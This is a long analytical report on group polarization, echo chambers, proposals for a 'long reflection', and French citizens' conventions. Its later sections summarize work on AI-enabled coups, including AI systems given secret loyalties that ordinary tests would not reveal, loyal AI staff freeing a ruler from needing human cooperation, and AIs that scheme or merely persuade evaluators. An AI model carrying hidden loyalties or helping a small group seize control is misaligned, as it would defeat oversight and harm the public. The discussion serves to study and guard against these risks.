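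| Moderator and discussion rules | Neither | Both |
| Average view afterwards | More extreme on both sides | Opponents milder, supporters slightly more favourable |

### What could explain the contrast

The Finnish researchers credit the combination of moderators, rules and information. Schkade and colleagues had suggested that outside administrators or independent information could dampen polarization, but might also intensify it. Every Finnish group had the same safeguards, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Comparing the two studies can't isolate the safeguards' effect either, because the studies differ in several other ways.

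The briefing alone was probably not enough. Participants' correct answers about immigration rose from 43 to 63 per cent, with similar gains in every kind of group, but opponents who learned more did not change their views more. Learning the facts may have kept supporters from becoming more extreme, since in their like-minded groups only those who learned little did so.

The Finnish groups were also less like-minded than the name suggests. The opponents of immigration in them began about two points below the middle of a 14-point scale, so many were only mildly opposed and could probably think of arguments on the other side. The 97 invited opponents who never appeared were more hostile to immigration on average than the 86 who did. Those who came didn't know that everyone around them agreed, so they had less reason to compete in showing commitment, and some may have argued as though they had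 to convince people who disagreed.

The choice of subject may matter most. Nearly all the opinion change in Finland was towards a more favourable view of immigration, whatever the make-up of the group. Participants may have felt that their hosts at the university expected tolerant answers, although the surveys were anonymous and opponents' views kept shifting after they went home. The researchers also suggest that prejudiced arguments are hard to sustain when participants must give reasons that others could accept. They regard this as a merit of deliberation, and on immigration many people would agree. But this requirement also makes some conclusions harder to defend aloud, and a provider could present it as courtesy.

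### Changing what people see

If one-sided information is the problem, showing people less of it would be a simpler remedy. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 23,377 American users during the 2020 presidential election. The team included researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

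For three months, Facebook showed half the participants fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. The reduction applied to all posts from these sources, not just political ones. On a typical day, this group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 for the other participants. Such posts fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent of what the first group saw. Posts from sources with the opposite leaning rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, and posts from sources with no clear leaning made up most of the difference.

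After the election, surveys compared the two groups on eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers detected no effect on any of them and could rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

This is evidence against blaming polarization mainly on one-sided feeds, but it doesn't contradict the Colorado result. Politics made up about 7 per cent of what a typical user saw, and a feed is a small part of what most people read and hear. Participants scrolled past posts, whereas people in Colorado had to explain themselves to others who answered back. An AI adviser is more like the discussion group in this respect. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one conversation with an AI moved people's policy views by many points, although most of the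 effect later faded.

Nyhan and colleagues also point out that, for ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and that increasing it might have a larger effect. A three-month change also could not show the effects of earlier years of Facebook use.

One result suggests that people partly resist such changes. People who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to click on, like or comment on those they did see, and less likely to respond to each post from the other side. A provider can show its members opposing views without getting them to take those views seriously.

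### Not hearing outsiders and not trusting them

Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which most writers on echo chambers treat as the same thing. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, often by accident. Someone who gets all her news from friends who teach aesthetics may know a lot about new opera but not that her country is sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, people have learned to distrust outsiders, though they may hear from them every day. To belong, they must accept certain beliefs, including reasons to trust insiders and dismiss everyone else.

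Exposure to outside views can burst a bubble, since the woman with the opera-loving friends has no reason to disbelieve a newspaper someone hands her. In an echo chamber, exposure may do nothing or make matters worse. Suppose the leader of a moral community tells its members that outsiders will call it a cult because they are afraid of what it has discovered. If an outsider then calls it a cult, the prediction comes true and gives members some reason to trust the leader more. Nguyen takes this mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it "evidential preemption".

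Sunstein observed that a separated group can come to discredit outside views, so that nothing interrupts its polarization. But as Nguyen points out, most of Sunstein's remedies increase exposure to other views, for example through public websites that carry a range of opinion. These would work for bubbles, but two communities that had each learned to distrust the other during a long separation would need something else.

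The Facebook experiment manipulated exposure but not trust, so Nguyen could accept its result without giving up his argument. The result doesn't confirm his argument either, because feeds may have little influence on anyone. A better test would measure beforehand how far people trust sources on the other side, then compare the effect of exposure on those with more and less trust. Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences by ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy and previous exposure, and found none, but they didn't divide people by trust.

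Nguyen draws mainly on a study of American conservative talk radio and on individual cases, so his evidence can show how an echo chamber works but not how many people live in one. His most hopeful case is Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father raised him to lead the movement. Most students at Black's college shunned him, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited him to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson and then spent years rebuilding his view of the world. If this case is typical, people in an echo chamber need to trust an outsider before they will take the outsider's arguments seriously. Nguyen admits he doesn't know how to build such trust reliably.

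Moral questions may be especially prone to this problem. People can judge an engineer's expertise by whether her bridges stay up, but Nguyen suggests that there may be no comparable test of moral expertise. A person who runs her own environment and picks advisers whose judgements sound right to her can therefore build an echo chamber in good faith, without a cult leader or a company leading her into it.

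### The case for like-minded company

Mixed groups also have drawbacks. In civic forums, participants who are white, male, highly educated or in professional jobs often talk more and influence decisions more, despite the organizers' efforts to prevent it. People who hold an unpopular view and have little practice in argument may drop the view at the first clever objection, before finding out how much there is to say for it. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, who used data from the Finnish experiment, observe in *Talking with like-minded people* that such people can find it easier to take part in politics among their peers.

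*Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) recommends giving disempowered groups time to deliberate among themselves as part of a larger forum. Former prisoners, for instance, might first work out together what they think is wrong with how the state punishes, then defend that view to judges and victims of crime. In the paper's case studies, participants in such enclaves gained knowledge and confidence, considered a range of views, and persuaded outsiders that their deliberations were legitimate. Case studies can show that enclaves sometimes avoid polarization, but not how often they do.

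A group that becomes more extreme may still be right. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) object to treating moderation as the good outcome of a discussion and polarization as the suspicious one. In the Finnish data, people who became more extreme had much the same social, cognitive and emotional profiles as people who became more moderate, so neither group had an obvious defect that would be a reason to discount its conclusions.

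Distrust of outsiders can also be justified. Nguyen gives the example of an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise, who would have done well to believe that most people around him were corrupt and out to undermine his convictions. From the inside, his situation would have looked much like an echo chamber. An administrator therefore can't identify a bad environment from its structure alone, and has to judge whether the outsiders deserve the distrust, which is often part of the moral dispute.

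### When people choose their own rules

If the Finnish safeguards work, a provider could let people reflect with others who share their outlook and still limit polarization by supplying outside information and a moderator who makes sure that quieter members speak. The early stages could take place among friends and the later ones in mixed groups, where the Finnish opponents' views moved furthest. A state that licensed providers could require moderators and briefings without dictating who belongs to which community, though it could not make people trust outsiders.

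However, the Finnish researchers set the rules and assigned participants to groups at random, whereas members in a market would choose their own rules and groups. Many of the most hostile opponents of immigration stayed away from a single day of moderated discussion, even though everyone who completed it received a gift certificate worth 90 euros. People like them might well prefer a provider with fewer rules and more sympathetic company. Competition could then sort people by their willingness to be challenged, leaving those who most need safeguards with the weakest ones.

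The experiments also involved strangers who met briefly. Members of a permanent community would become friends, marry one another and build their reputations there. Sunstein expects this kind of solidarity to strengthen polarization. A moderator who can keep a conversation fair for one day may find it harder to do so after ten years, especially if the members pay the moderator's salary.

Some members would never have chosen their environment. Nguyen describes a teenager whose parents and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. When she finally meets the wider world, she carefully checks new sources against what she learned growing up, and so rejects them. The right to switch providers gives her little protection, since she would judge the alternatives by the same standards. Contact with outsiders during childhood might help her more, but her parents would have to allow it or someone with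 authority over them would have to insist on it.

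## One reflection for all of humanity: proposals and objections

An authority that could require outside contact for every child would need some power over every community. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection" that would also involve every community, but its purpose is to settle humanity's values before anyone takes irreversible steps, such as colonizing other star systems.

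### What Ord and MacAskill propose

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides history into three stages. The first began in 1945, when people acquired the means to destroy themselves. He puts the risk of catastrophe this century at one in six. If people bring that risk close to zero, they can begin the second stage, the long reflection, and decide which future would be best. They would start building that future only in the third stage.

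In 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, with far better technology and knowledge than today's, but without trying to spread to the stars. He thought this a small delay for a species that might last billions of years. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay, argues that a delay might be worthwhile because settlers who left Earth a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and settlers today might take factory farming.

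Ord names no body to run the long reflection and writes "we" throughout the passage that introduces it. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, he didn't intend the idea as an exact plan. MichaelA (2020) records in *Quotes about the long reflection* that the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford put the idea on its research agenda but left open how to implement it.

MacAskill describes his proposal in more detail in *What We Owe the Future*. He wants many societies to try different ways of living, with fairly free migration between them and international rules to stop any one from dominating the rest. This resembles a market in providers more than a sanctuary. It needs somebody to enforce the rules between societies, but not to manage the debate inside them.

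In January 2026, MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* set out a broader goal, viatopia. A society has reached viatopia when it is on course for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In such a society, catastrophe is unlikely, many options are still open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. A world government or a hundred countries bound by a few treaties might meet this description, so viatopia is a standard for judging administrators that doesn't specify who they should be.

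### A convention that extends its own term

People might agree to wait one year even if they would never agree to wait 10,000. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that short periods of reflection could grow into longer ones. He imagines a global convention whose members keep extending its term as they discover new considerations. For example, delegates might meet for a year to divide up the resources of space and realize in the tenth month that they don't know whether digital minds can suffer. They might then add five years to find out, and come across another question in the fourth year.

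MacAskill noticed that power can grow in the same way, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the leaders of a world government can entrench themselves for a short time, they may use that time to entrench themselves for longer. For example, in ten secure years they might be able to build a police force of loyal machines, which could keep them in office for another fifty.

A convention that can extend its own term might do so because its delegates have found another important question or because they enjoy being in charge, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. People outside the convention could vote on each extension, but the result would then depend heavily on what happens if the vote fails. If the ban on settling space lapses, anyone eager to launch only has to block a renewal. If the ban continues until everyone agrees to lift it, a small group can keep it in force forever.

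### The case for a single arrangement

A community that reasons badly inside its own borders harms mainly its own members, at least for a while. But if it launches self-copying probes towards other galaxies, it may decide the outcome for everyone, however carefully other communities are reflecting, because nobody could catch the probes.

Voluntary restraint is a poor basis for a very long reflection, because small risks of this kind add up. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 governments and companies are able to launch, and each has one chance in 10,000 of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one launches is about 1 per cent in the first year, 63 per cent over a century and almost 100 per cent over 10,000 years.

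Protection may also work better on a large scale. If Christiano is right that detecting a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as creating one, a small community with a weak AI can't defend itself against a rich community with a strong AI. A consortium could give everyone the best available defence and give poor people the same adviser as rich people.

These arguments don't all support the same institution. The danger from a single defector calls for a common rule against irreversible acts, which would leave people free to read, hear and discuss what they like. The need for scale supports a shared defence that many separate environments could use. Public money could pay for equal access to competing advisers. A sanctuary would provide all of this, but it would also put one administrator in charge of everyone's information and advice, which none of the three arguments requires.

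### Can one be enforced without the other?

Whether a common rule can stay separate from control over ideas depends on what the rule forbids.

| Forbidden act | What inspectors would have to examine | Effect on reading and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Launching probes to other stars | Launch sites and orbits | Almost none |
| Training an AI above a set size | Large data centres and sales of chips | Small |
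| Making a new plague | Laboratories, orders for DNA and some designs | Secrecy about certain technical details |
| Ordering AIs to enforce a creed forever | The AIs' standing instructions | Inspectors learn what each community believes |
| Converting most of humanity with persuasive AI | Conversations | Inspectors decide which arguments people may hear |

The rule against launches is the easiest to separate from control over ideas. Similarly, inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty account for uranium and plutonium, while citizens of the countries they visit remain free to argue that their government should build a bomb. But North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The world survived that defection, whereas a single successful launch of self-copying probes might be enough to defeat a ban on settling space.

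Mass persuasion is the hardest case. An AI that converts most people to one creed might change the future as permanently as a fleet of probes, which is a reason to count mass persuasion as an irreversible act. Someone would then have to judge which arguments are dangerous, and that would turn the common rule into a sanctuary. The rule might limit methods rather than content, for instance by capping the number of messages an AI may send or requiring it to identify itself. But such limits wouldn't stop a patient campaign by many small senders.

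Tools built to enforce a ban can also be used for other purposes. A system that searches private messages for plans to build a plague can search them for heresy after a small change to its instructions. Inspectors who can see only chips, rockets and laboratories would be much harder to turn into censors, but they would also miss more violations. A practical test is whether people may campaign openly to end the ban, because an authority that forbids this is already administering what they think about.

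### Hanson on gradual change

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the proposal would require far more control than its supporters realize. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he criticizes the plan to hold off irreversible change while people work out what matters. Most irreversible change, he argues, comes from many small, similar choices that add up within a few decades. A language can die out because thousands of parents each decide to speak a more useful one to their children. It is then hard to revive, even though no single parent's choice was irreversible.

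To prevent such change for centuries, an authority would have to regulate a great deal of ordinary life. Hanson says this would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional disasters, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike. A reader of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum post that quotes his argument, replied that the disagreement comes down to values. Someone who is fairly content with wherever drift leads has little reason to make sacrifices to prevent it, while someone who expects drift to waste most of the future might sacrifice a lot.

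Supporters can also answer that, instead of stopping all lasting change, they could ban only launches and a few other acts and let languages, families and religions develop freely. That avoids the police state but gives up part of the original hope, because after two centuries of unregulated drift, the people who finally decide about space may hold values that nobody chose on reflection.

Gentler forms of central control can also do harm. A nudge makes one option more likely without forbidding the others, as when a canteen puts the fruit at the front. A sanctuary's adviser could nudge billions of people at once towards whatever way of life its administrators currently think best. Suppose 10 people in a town of 200 would have tried an unusual way of caring for elderly parents, and the adviser persuades nine of them to do the usual thing. If the unusual way was better, the town has one example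 to learn from instead of 10, and the same is true of every other town. Everyone is still free to choose, but fewer people try anything different, so people learn less from one another. Competing advisers would reduce this problem only if they nudged in different directions. An adviser that asked questions and left its user to answer them might avoid much of it.

### Does safety already require the big decisions?

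According to the EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection*, critics object that people almost certainly can't become safe without first making large, irreversible decisions that the reflection was meant to inform, such as those about global government, enhancing human minds and settling space.

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, gives nuclear war as an example. Ending the danger might require a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would be a momentous political choice that people might be unable to reverse. MacAskill also hoped that people with enhanced intelligence would take part in the reflection, but whether to enhance people is one of the questions it would have to answer.

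This objection is a serious problem for a strict sequence in which people first become safe, then reflect and then act. *An ecosystem of organizations to initiate a “Hasty Reflection”* describes the same tension between postponing risky decisions until after the reflection and postponing the reflection until after the danger. The circularity is less of a problem if safety comes in degrees. A twenty-year treaty on launches reduces one risk and commits people to much less than a world government would. People could use that time to think about the next step, which is roughly how MacAskill's convention would proceed.

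Reflection also doesn't have to be a separate period. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher quoted in *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024), suggests it could continue far into the future as new and perhaps local questions arise. This would avoid the circularity, but people would be reflecting while others competed, traded and settled new places. It would also leave very little for a single administrator to open or close.

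### Sacrifice and the temptation to defect

Stocker doubts that people could sustain the long reflection even if they reached it. Philosophers might enjoy it, but others would have to give up inventions and opportunities for the sake of people they would never meet. If it lasted ten thousand years, it would span about 500 generations. Longer lives would let people see the outcome they were working for, but whether to extend human life that far is another decision the reflection was meant to examine.

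Stocker also thinks selfish actors would have a reason to break the agreement. If the first group to explore the galaxy could claim most of it, each group would fear that another would go first. This fear would make groups more likely to break the agreement, because they gain less by keeping it if they expect others to break it. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

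Enforcing such an agreement would not necessarily require authoritarian government. Most countries stop people from profiting by murder without being authoritarian, partly because the forbidden act is narrow and usually leaves evidence. A ban on launches might work the same way if inspectors could see every launch site. The agreement could also reduce what a group would gain by defecting and going first, by guaranteeing each group a share of whatever people eventually settle. But each group would have to believe the guarantee. Aldred asks how a country that developed superintelligence before the others could prove that it would keep a promise to share power, and in 2024 he found no work on exactly that question.

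The strongest reply Stocker considers to his own objection is that AI might make the long reflection short. On one estimate he cites, all the humans who have ever lived have carried out about 10^36 mental computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 in a second, so it could match all of human thought in a millionth of a second. If moral questions only needed more computation, the answers might come before anyone had time to defect. Stocker responds that people would still have to build the computer and could make terrible mistakes in the process.

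He also questions whether there is a single answer to find. Following Isaiah Berlin, he argues that classical and Christian ideals are both admirable and that no state has been able to satisfy both. A long reflection might therefore end with several good ways to live that can't be combined. That possibility weakens the case for waiting until everyone agrees, but people could still learn through reflection that some options are worse than they thought, and then divide territory or trade.

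Stocker's remarks on Aristotle raise a harder problem for a sanctuary. MacAskill cites Aristotle's defence of slavery to show that even brilliant people can make terrible moral mistakes. Stocker thinks Aristotle may have defended slavery because his society depended on it, and asks whether philosophers in the long reflection would be any more honest about their own society. If that society's builders had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AIs to reach the long reflection, the philosophers would have a strong motive to conclude that AIs don't matter. People living under a different arrangement would have a weaker motive, but there would be no such people if all of humanity shared a single reflection.

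### Larks on stagnation

Aldred's reading list includes a 2022 criticism by a writer who uses the name Larks. Like Dai, Larks thinks competition has disciplined human reasoning, but is more concerned with whether ideas are tested against the physical world. A tribe with false beliefs about animals goes hungry, and a company that misunderstands its customers loses money. A society that stopped growing and devoted itself to philosophy would have fewer such tests. Beliefs might then spread because they were fun, signalled good character or made dissent risky.

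An obvious objection is that engineering can't reveal moral truths. Larks answers that practical work trains people to follow an argument and admit mistakes, and gives these habits prestige. Some moral questions also depend on facts, such as what happens when people get more freedom. As evidence, Larks compares universities unfavourably with businesses and says that Japan made no great advance during its centuries of isolation. Both examples are disputable, and neither isolates the effect of slower growth.

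Larks also expects people in a society without growth to compete for fixed resources. If people can only gain at one another's expense, they have a reason to invent moral arguments for why they deserve more. Such a society would produce plenty of moral debate, but much of it would be propaganda.

Migration could supply some of the missing tests, as MacAskill hopes, because people's decisions to move to a society are some evidence of what it is like. But Larks points out that a society can be pleasant because it lives off its neighbours. MacAskill's rules against domination could also stop the most attractive countries from admitting newcomers if those countries were already too powerful.

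Larks admits that it isn't entirely clear whether the long reflection would forbid economic growth. If the common rule covers only launches and a few other acts, businesses could still fail and scientists could still find out that they were wrong. The solar system's resources would last a long time, though not forever. The objection is therefore much stronger against a general pause than against a narrow ban. Larks concludes that people should reflect while they grow and settle space, but this would remove the ban as well and bring back the danger from whoever goes first.

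### How much can AI speed up?

By 2026 some supporters had come to think the long reflection could be short. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI might eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they could make alone in 1,000. MacAskill has also written that the process might not take long in calendar time. If so, a common ban would have to hold for a few years instead of hundreds of generations, and people would be much more likely to keep it.

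Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, objects that "reflection" covers two activities. The first is learning, or coming to believe more accurate things about the world. AI could speed this up enormously, especially if people simply accepted what it told them. The second, which he calls becoming, is changing what one values and how one decides. Torges thinks becoming takes experience and practice, and so happens at roughly the pace of a human life.

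One of his examples concerns revenge. An AI simulates a man's future many times and tells him that, if he became a more whole person, he would no longer want revenge. The prediction may be accurate, but the man still wants revenge. For his values to change, he would have to live through that development or something like it. The simulation also depends on a choice about how he reflects. If he would forgive his enemy after years of meditation but not after years of studying justice, the AI can report both results but cannot say which he should follow.

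Torges allows that AI could help more if there are moral facts and people care about them. His distinction is also less sharp than it sounds, because faster learning can sometimes change values quickly. A woman who learns that her brother didn't betray her, for example, may stop wanting revenge within a minute. But many changes in values don't happen this way, and a person can know all the relevant facts and remain bitter.

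If Torges is right, people would need protection for decades, because their values would still be changing long after AI had answered their factual questions. That strengthens the case for a durable common ban but adds little to the case for a common administrator. Torges compares AI's proper role to that of a mentor, coach, friend or artist, and people have usually found their own friends and mentors. A long period of protection would also give anyone who captured a sanctuary more time to shape people's values.

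### Handing the decisions to AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could become wiser, kinder and more knowledgeable than people and could respond to dangers that develop too fast for human politics. These AIs should be willing to revise their values in response to good arguments, because an AI that preserved the values of the 2020s would also preserve their mistakes.

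The pseudonymous blogger sets conditions for this handoff. People should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. The AIs should be good at philosophy, be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over, and have stable goals but still be open to good reasons. They should first prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then advise on major decisions for a time before making them.

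If there are moral truths, the AIs would look for them. If there aren't, they could act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its support among people who had reflected ideally. In the post's example, half the seats go to the view that total welfare should be as high as possible, 30 per cent to the view that an act is good only if it benefits someone in particular, and 20 per cent to the view that an extra life improves the world only if it goes well enough. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would achieve less than a tenth as much as the best possible world, and that a world with no moral plan would achieve less than a tenth as much as the compromise. These guesses explain the blogger's willingness to take control away from people.

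Torges's argument creates a difficulty for this parliament. To assign the seats, the AIs must predict what people would believe after ideal reflection, but different ways of reflecting may give different answers, and someone has to choose between them. As Torges says, a person who hands over a decision still has to decide which AI to hand it to. One AI would serve the values he has now, another would serve the values he might come to have, and a third would serve the moral truth even if he disliked it.

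Bentham's Bulldog compares the handoff to electing representatives. Voters can remove representatives at the next election, but they could not easily remove AIs that controlled the legal system, and according to the post, AIs would eventually have to control it. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that people might keep nearby resources and let AIs manage the rest of space, which would protect ordinary human life from strange moral conclusions if the AIs kept to the agreement.

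The post also suggests giving political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. If each copy had a vote, however, a company could win an election by running another billion copies of an AI that agreed with it, so someone would need to control who could create voters.

Under this plan, people would need protection before the handoff, while they decided whether the AIs had met the conditions, but they wouldn't need a sanctuary for settling the future of the galaxy. The post suggests asking philosophers whether the AIs were better at philosophy than the best humans, but an AI that was only better at persuading philosophers might also pass. After the handoff, the most important environment would be the one in which the AIs reflected, and whoever trained them would be its first administrator.

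Some decisions will come too early to leave to aligned superintelligence. In discussing what people can leave to it, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make exceptions for problems that arise early and opportunities that close early. The essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* goes further and argues that people are too flawed to build such powerful systems yet, because they lack a workable moral theory and don't realize how bad they are at philosophy. It adds that even AIs that sincerely helped them think might not be enough. On this view, people need a protected environment before they build superintelligence, which is when they have the least help in running one.

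### How someone could seize a consortium

A single state could run the common ban or the sanctuary, but other states would have good reason to distrust it. Aldred lists several proposals for international bodies, including a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop advanced AI on behalf of many countries. These bodies are meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and he suggests that they might later support a long reflection. Even with many member countries, though, one person could still gain control of a consortium.

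*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways in which AI could help a small group take power, and each could happen inside a consortium. The director could make the AI staff loyal to him personally. A company supplying the adviser could give it a secret loyalty that ordinary tests wouldn't reveal. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves, so that nobody else could check or resist what they did.

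AI that is personally loyal to a ruler is dangerous because it could free him from needing other people's cooperation. Dean Ball points out in his 2026 essay *These Parchment Barriers* that governments have depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI may replace the soldiers and officials, and data centres may replace the taxpayers. Today, a director who wanted to ban a moral view from a sanctuary would have to persuade thousands of employees to carry out the order, and some of them would talk to journalists. With a loyal AI staff, he could ban it by changing an instruction.

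In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), Torges estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. He assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it, and he describes his figures as partly gut estimates. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, which is lower mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. A state-run sanctuary would give a head of government one more tool for concentrating power. Governments have already captured less powerful institutions, such as Polish public television.

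Davidson and colleagues recommend setting clear rules for the legitimate use of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several actors the power to prevent a coup. A consortium could require several members to approve any change to its AI adviser's instructions. It could also let each member's experts test the adviser, and have one body write the rules and another check the systems. The adviser could refuse orders that broke the published rules, whoever gave them.

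A simple calculation shows the benefits and limits of shared approval. Suppose a consortium has five members, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to abuse it.

| Who must approve a change | Chance that captured members can force one | Chance that captured members can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of five members | 0.9% | 0.9% |
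| All five members | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule is much safer than a lone administrator in this example. Requiring unanimity makes a hostile change almost impossible, but it also lets one captured member stop the others from correcting a mistake. A consortium might therefore require unanimity to add a restriction on what people can discuss, but only a majority to remove one.

The calculation depends on the members being independent. If all five use AI from the same company, one secret loyalty could compromise them together, and the chance of capture might be close to that of a single administrator. The members would need systems from different developers, or at least the ability to examine one another's. Members could also agree to abuse the consortium without being captured. Five governments that all disliked criticism of their treatment of prisoners could openly vote to keep such criticism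 out of a sanctuary without any safeguard failing.

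## French citizens' conventions: a forum run by the state

No state has built a sanctuary, but France has three times run a small public forum that resembles one. The organizers chose people by lot, brought them to Paris, supplied experts and facilitators, and asked them what the country should do. MacAskill's global convention would be a far larger and longer version. The first French convention, in 2019 and 2020, had 150 members and dealt with climate change. The second, from December 2022 to April 2023, discussed the end of life, and the third, in 2025, discussed how to organize children's time.

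The end-of-life convention comes closest to moral reflection, because its 184 members had to say whether the law should allow assisted dying. The term covers assisted suicide, in which patients take a lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, in which someone else gives it to them.

### Nine weekends in Paris

The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a state advisory assembly of unions, employers and associations, ran the convention. Recruiters called randomly generated phone numbers and selected people so that the group would roughly match the population in sex, age, region, education, occupation and type of town. *Learnings from the French Citizens' Convention on the End of Life* (Ehsassi and Landemore, 2023) reports that some organizers also wanted a balance of religions and opinions, but the recruiters didn't ask about religion because the subject is sensitive in France.

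In *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023). Volumes 1 and 2*, Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro found that the members matched the population well in sex, age and region, but included too many graduates, managers and city dwellers. Volunteers may also differ from other people in ways no quota covers. Hoibian, Albérola and Taboury, who evaluated the end-of-life convention for the CESE, note that 48 per cent of the climate convention's members trusted other people, compared with 18 per cent of the public.

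Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set the question, which was whether the existing system of end-of-life care suited every situation or needed changes. Members spent two weekends learning about the subject, four deliberating and three writing their answer. They heard nearly 70 speakers, including religious leaders, philosophers, nurses and campaigners on both sides. Members asked for some of the speakers and the organizers asked for others, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2023). Members also arranged their own visits to palliative care wards, which treat the suffering of people who are dying.

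A 14-person governance committee designed the process. Six worked for the CESE, and the others included experts in ethics, law and palliative care, as well as two former members of the climate convention. Facilitators from several organizations led discussions in groups of up to 60, tried to draw out quieter members, and turned hundreds of remarks into proposals to vote on. Four outside experts, called guarantors, were responsible for making sure everyone received a fair hearing.

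### The votes, and who changed their minds

On 19 February 2023, 75 per cent of those voting wanted to open access to assisted dying and 19 per cent did not, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir*. In the final figures, 76 per cent were in favour and 23 per cent against, but no single version of the policy won a majority. The official CESE report records that 40 per cent wanted patients to choose between assisted suicide and euthanasia, while 28 per cent wanted euthanasia only as an exception. Another 10 per cent supported assisted suicide alone and 3 per cent euthanasia alone.

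On the last weekend, 92 per cent approved the report as a whole. If roughly the same people voted both times, almost two-thirds of the opponents must have approved a report whose main conclusion they rejected.

Hoibian and colleagues surveyed 123 convention members afterwards. More than half said they had changed their minds at least once. A quarter had settled on a view during the first two weekends, nearly half during the deliberation phase and 22 per cent only while writing the report. The members answered from memory, and manual workers made up 8 per cent of the convention but only 1 per cent of the respondents.

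Researchers who attended the sessions also gave members questionnaires at the end of each phase. One of them, Baptiste Bayon, concluded that support for assisted dying rose because undecided people made a choice, according to Logiques de l'Agir's *Résumés des interventions* (2024), a set of conference abstracts. The two votes fit this explanation, since the share of people who said neither yes nor no fell from 6 per cent in February to about 1 per cent in the final vote. Opponents gained most of the difference. Few people seem to have switched sides, so many of the changes of mind that members reported may have been about the details.

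President Macron received the members the next day and promised a bill by the end of the summer, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir sous conditions* reports. The government didn't present a bill until April 2024. Members later gave evidence to a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

Macron promised the climate convention, whose members were supposed to help write a law, that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but he then dropped or weakened many of them. Officials therefore repeatedly told members of the end-of-life convention that their role was only advisory. One member complained to the evaluators that this made the work feel pointless, as if the convention were just an enlarged opinion poll. A government has less reason to steer an advisory convention because it can ignore unwelcome answers,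 but it can also publicize only the answers it likes.

### Where the organizers had influence

Heard and Padis (2022), of the think tank Terra Nova, warned in *Fin de vie* before the convention began that the wording of the question would be "essential". Borne's question didn't mention assisted dying, and members could answer that nothing needed to change. The climate convention had less freedom, because it was asked to find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 and couldn't easily conclude that France should cut them less. The convention on children's time had to say how to organize their days better, which also assumes that something should change.

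However, Macron announced the end-of-life convention on the same day that the national ethics committee published its opinion that there was an ethical way to allow assisted dying.

Alliance VITA, which campaigns against assisted dying, complained that the people describing foreign practice were all activists with nothing critical to say. The published list of hearings partly supports this. On the first weekend, members heard a Belgian doctor and two representatives of Dignitas, a Swiss organization that helps people to end their lives. The second panel on foreign practice included Theo Boer, a former member of the Dutch committee that reviews euthanasia cases and now a critic of the practice, but it met six weeks later, after the supporters had made the first impression. Members had also heard a debate between the head of a right-to-die association and the head of the palliative care society,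 so the programme as a whole was more balanced than its opening.

The strongest criticism from academic observers concerns the voting. Chloé Santoro argues that the organizers underestimated questions about when and how to vote, and that the votes partly steered the deliberation and its results. Her abstract omits the case studies behind this conclusion, but the official vote tables show how this could happen. A proposal to raise palliative care spending above the current €3 per person, to a minimum to be defined later, won 88 per cent support. A proposal to raise it to €15 won 51 per cent, short of the 66 per cent needed for inclusion in the report. Whoever chooses whether people vote on the vague or the precise version therefore has a lot of influence over whether the convention appears united.

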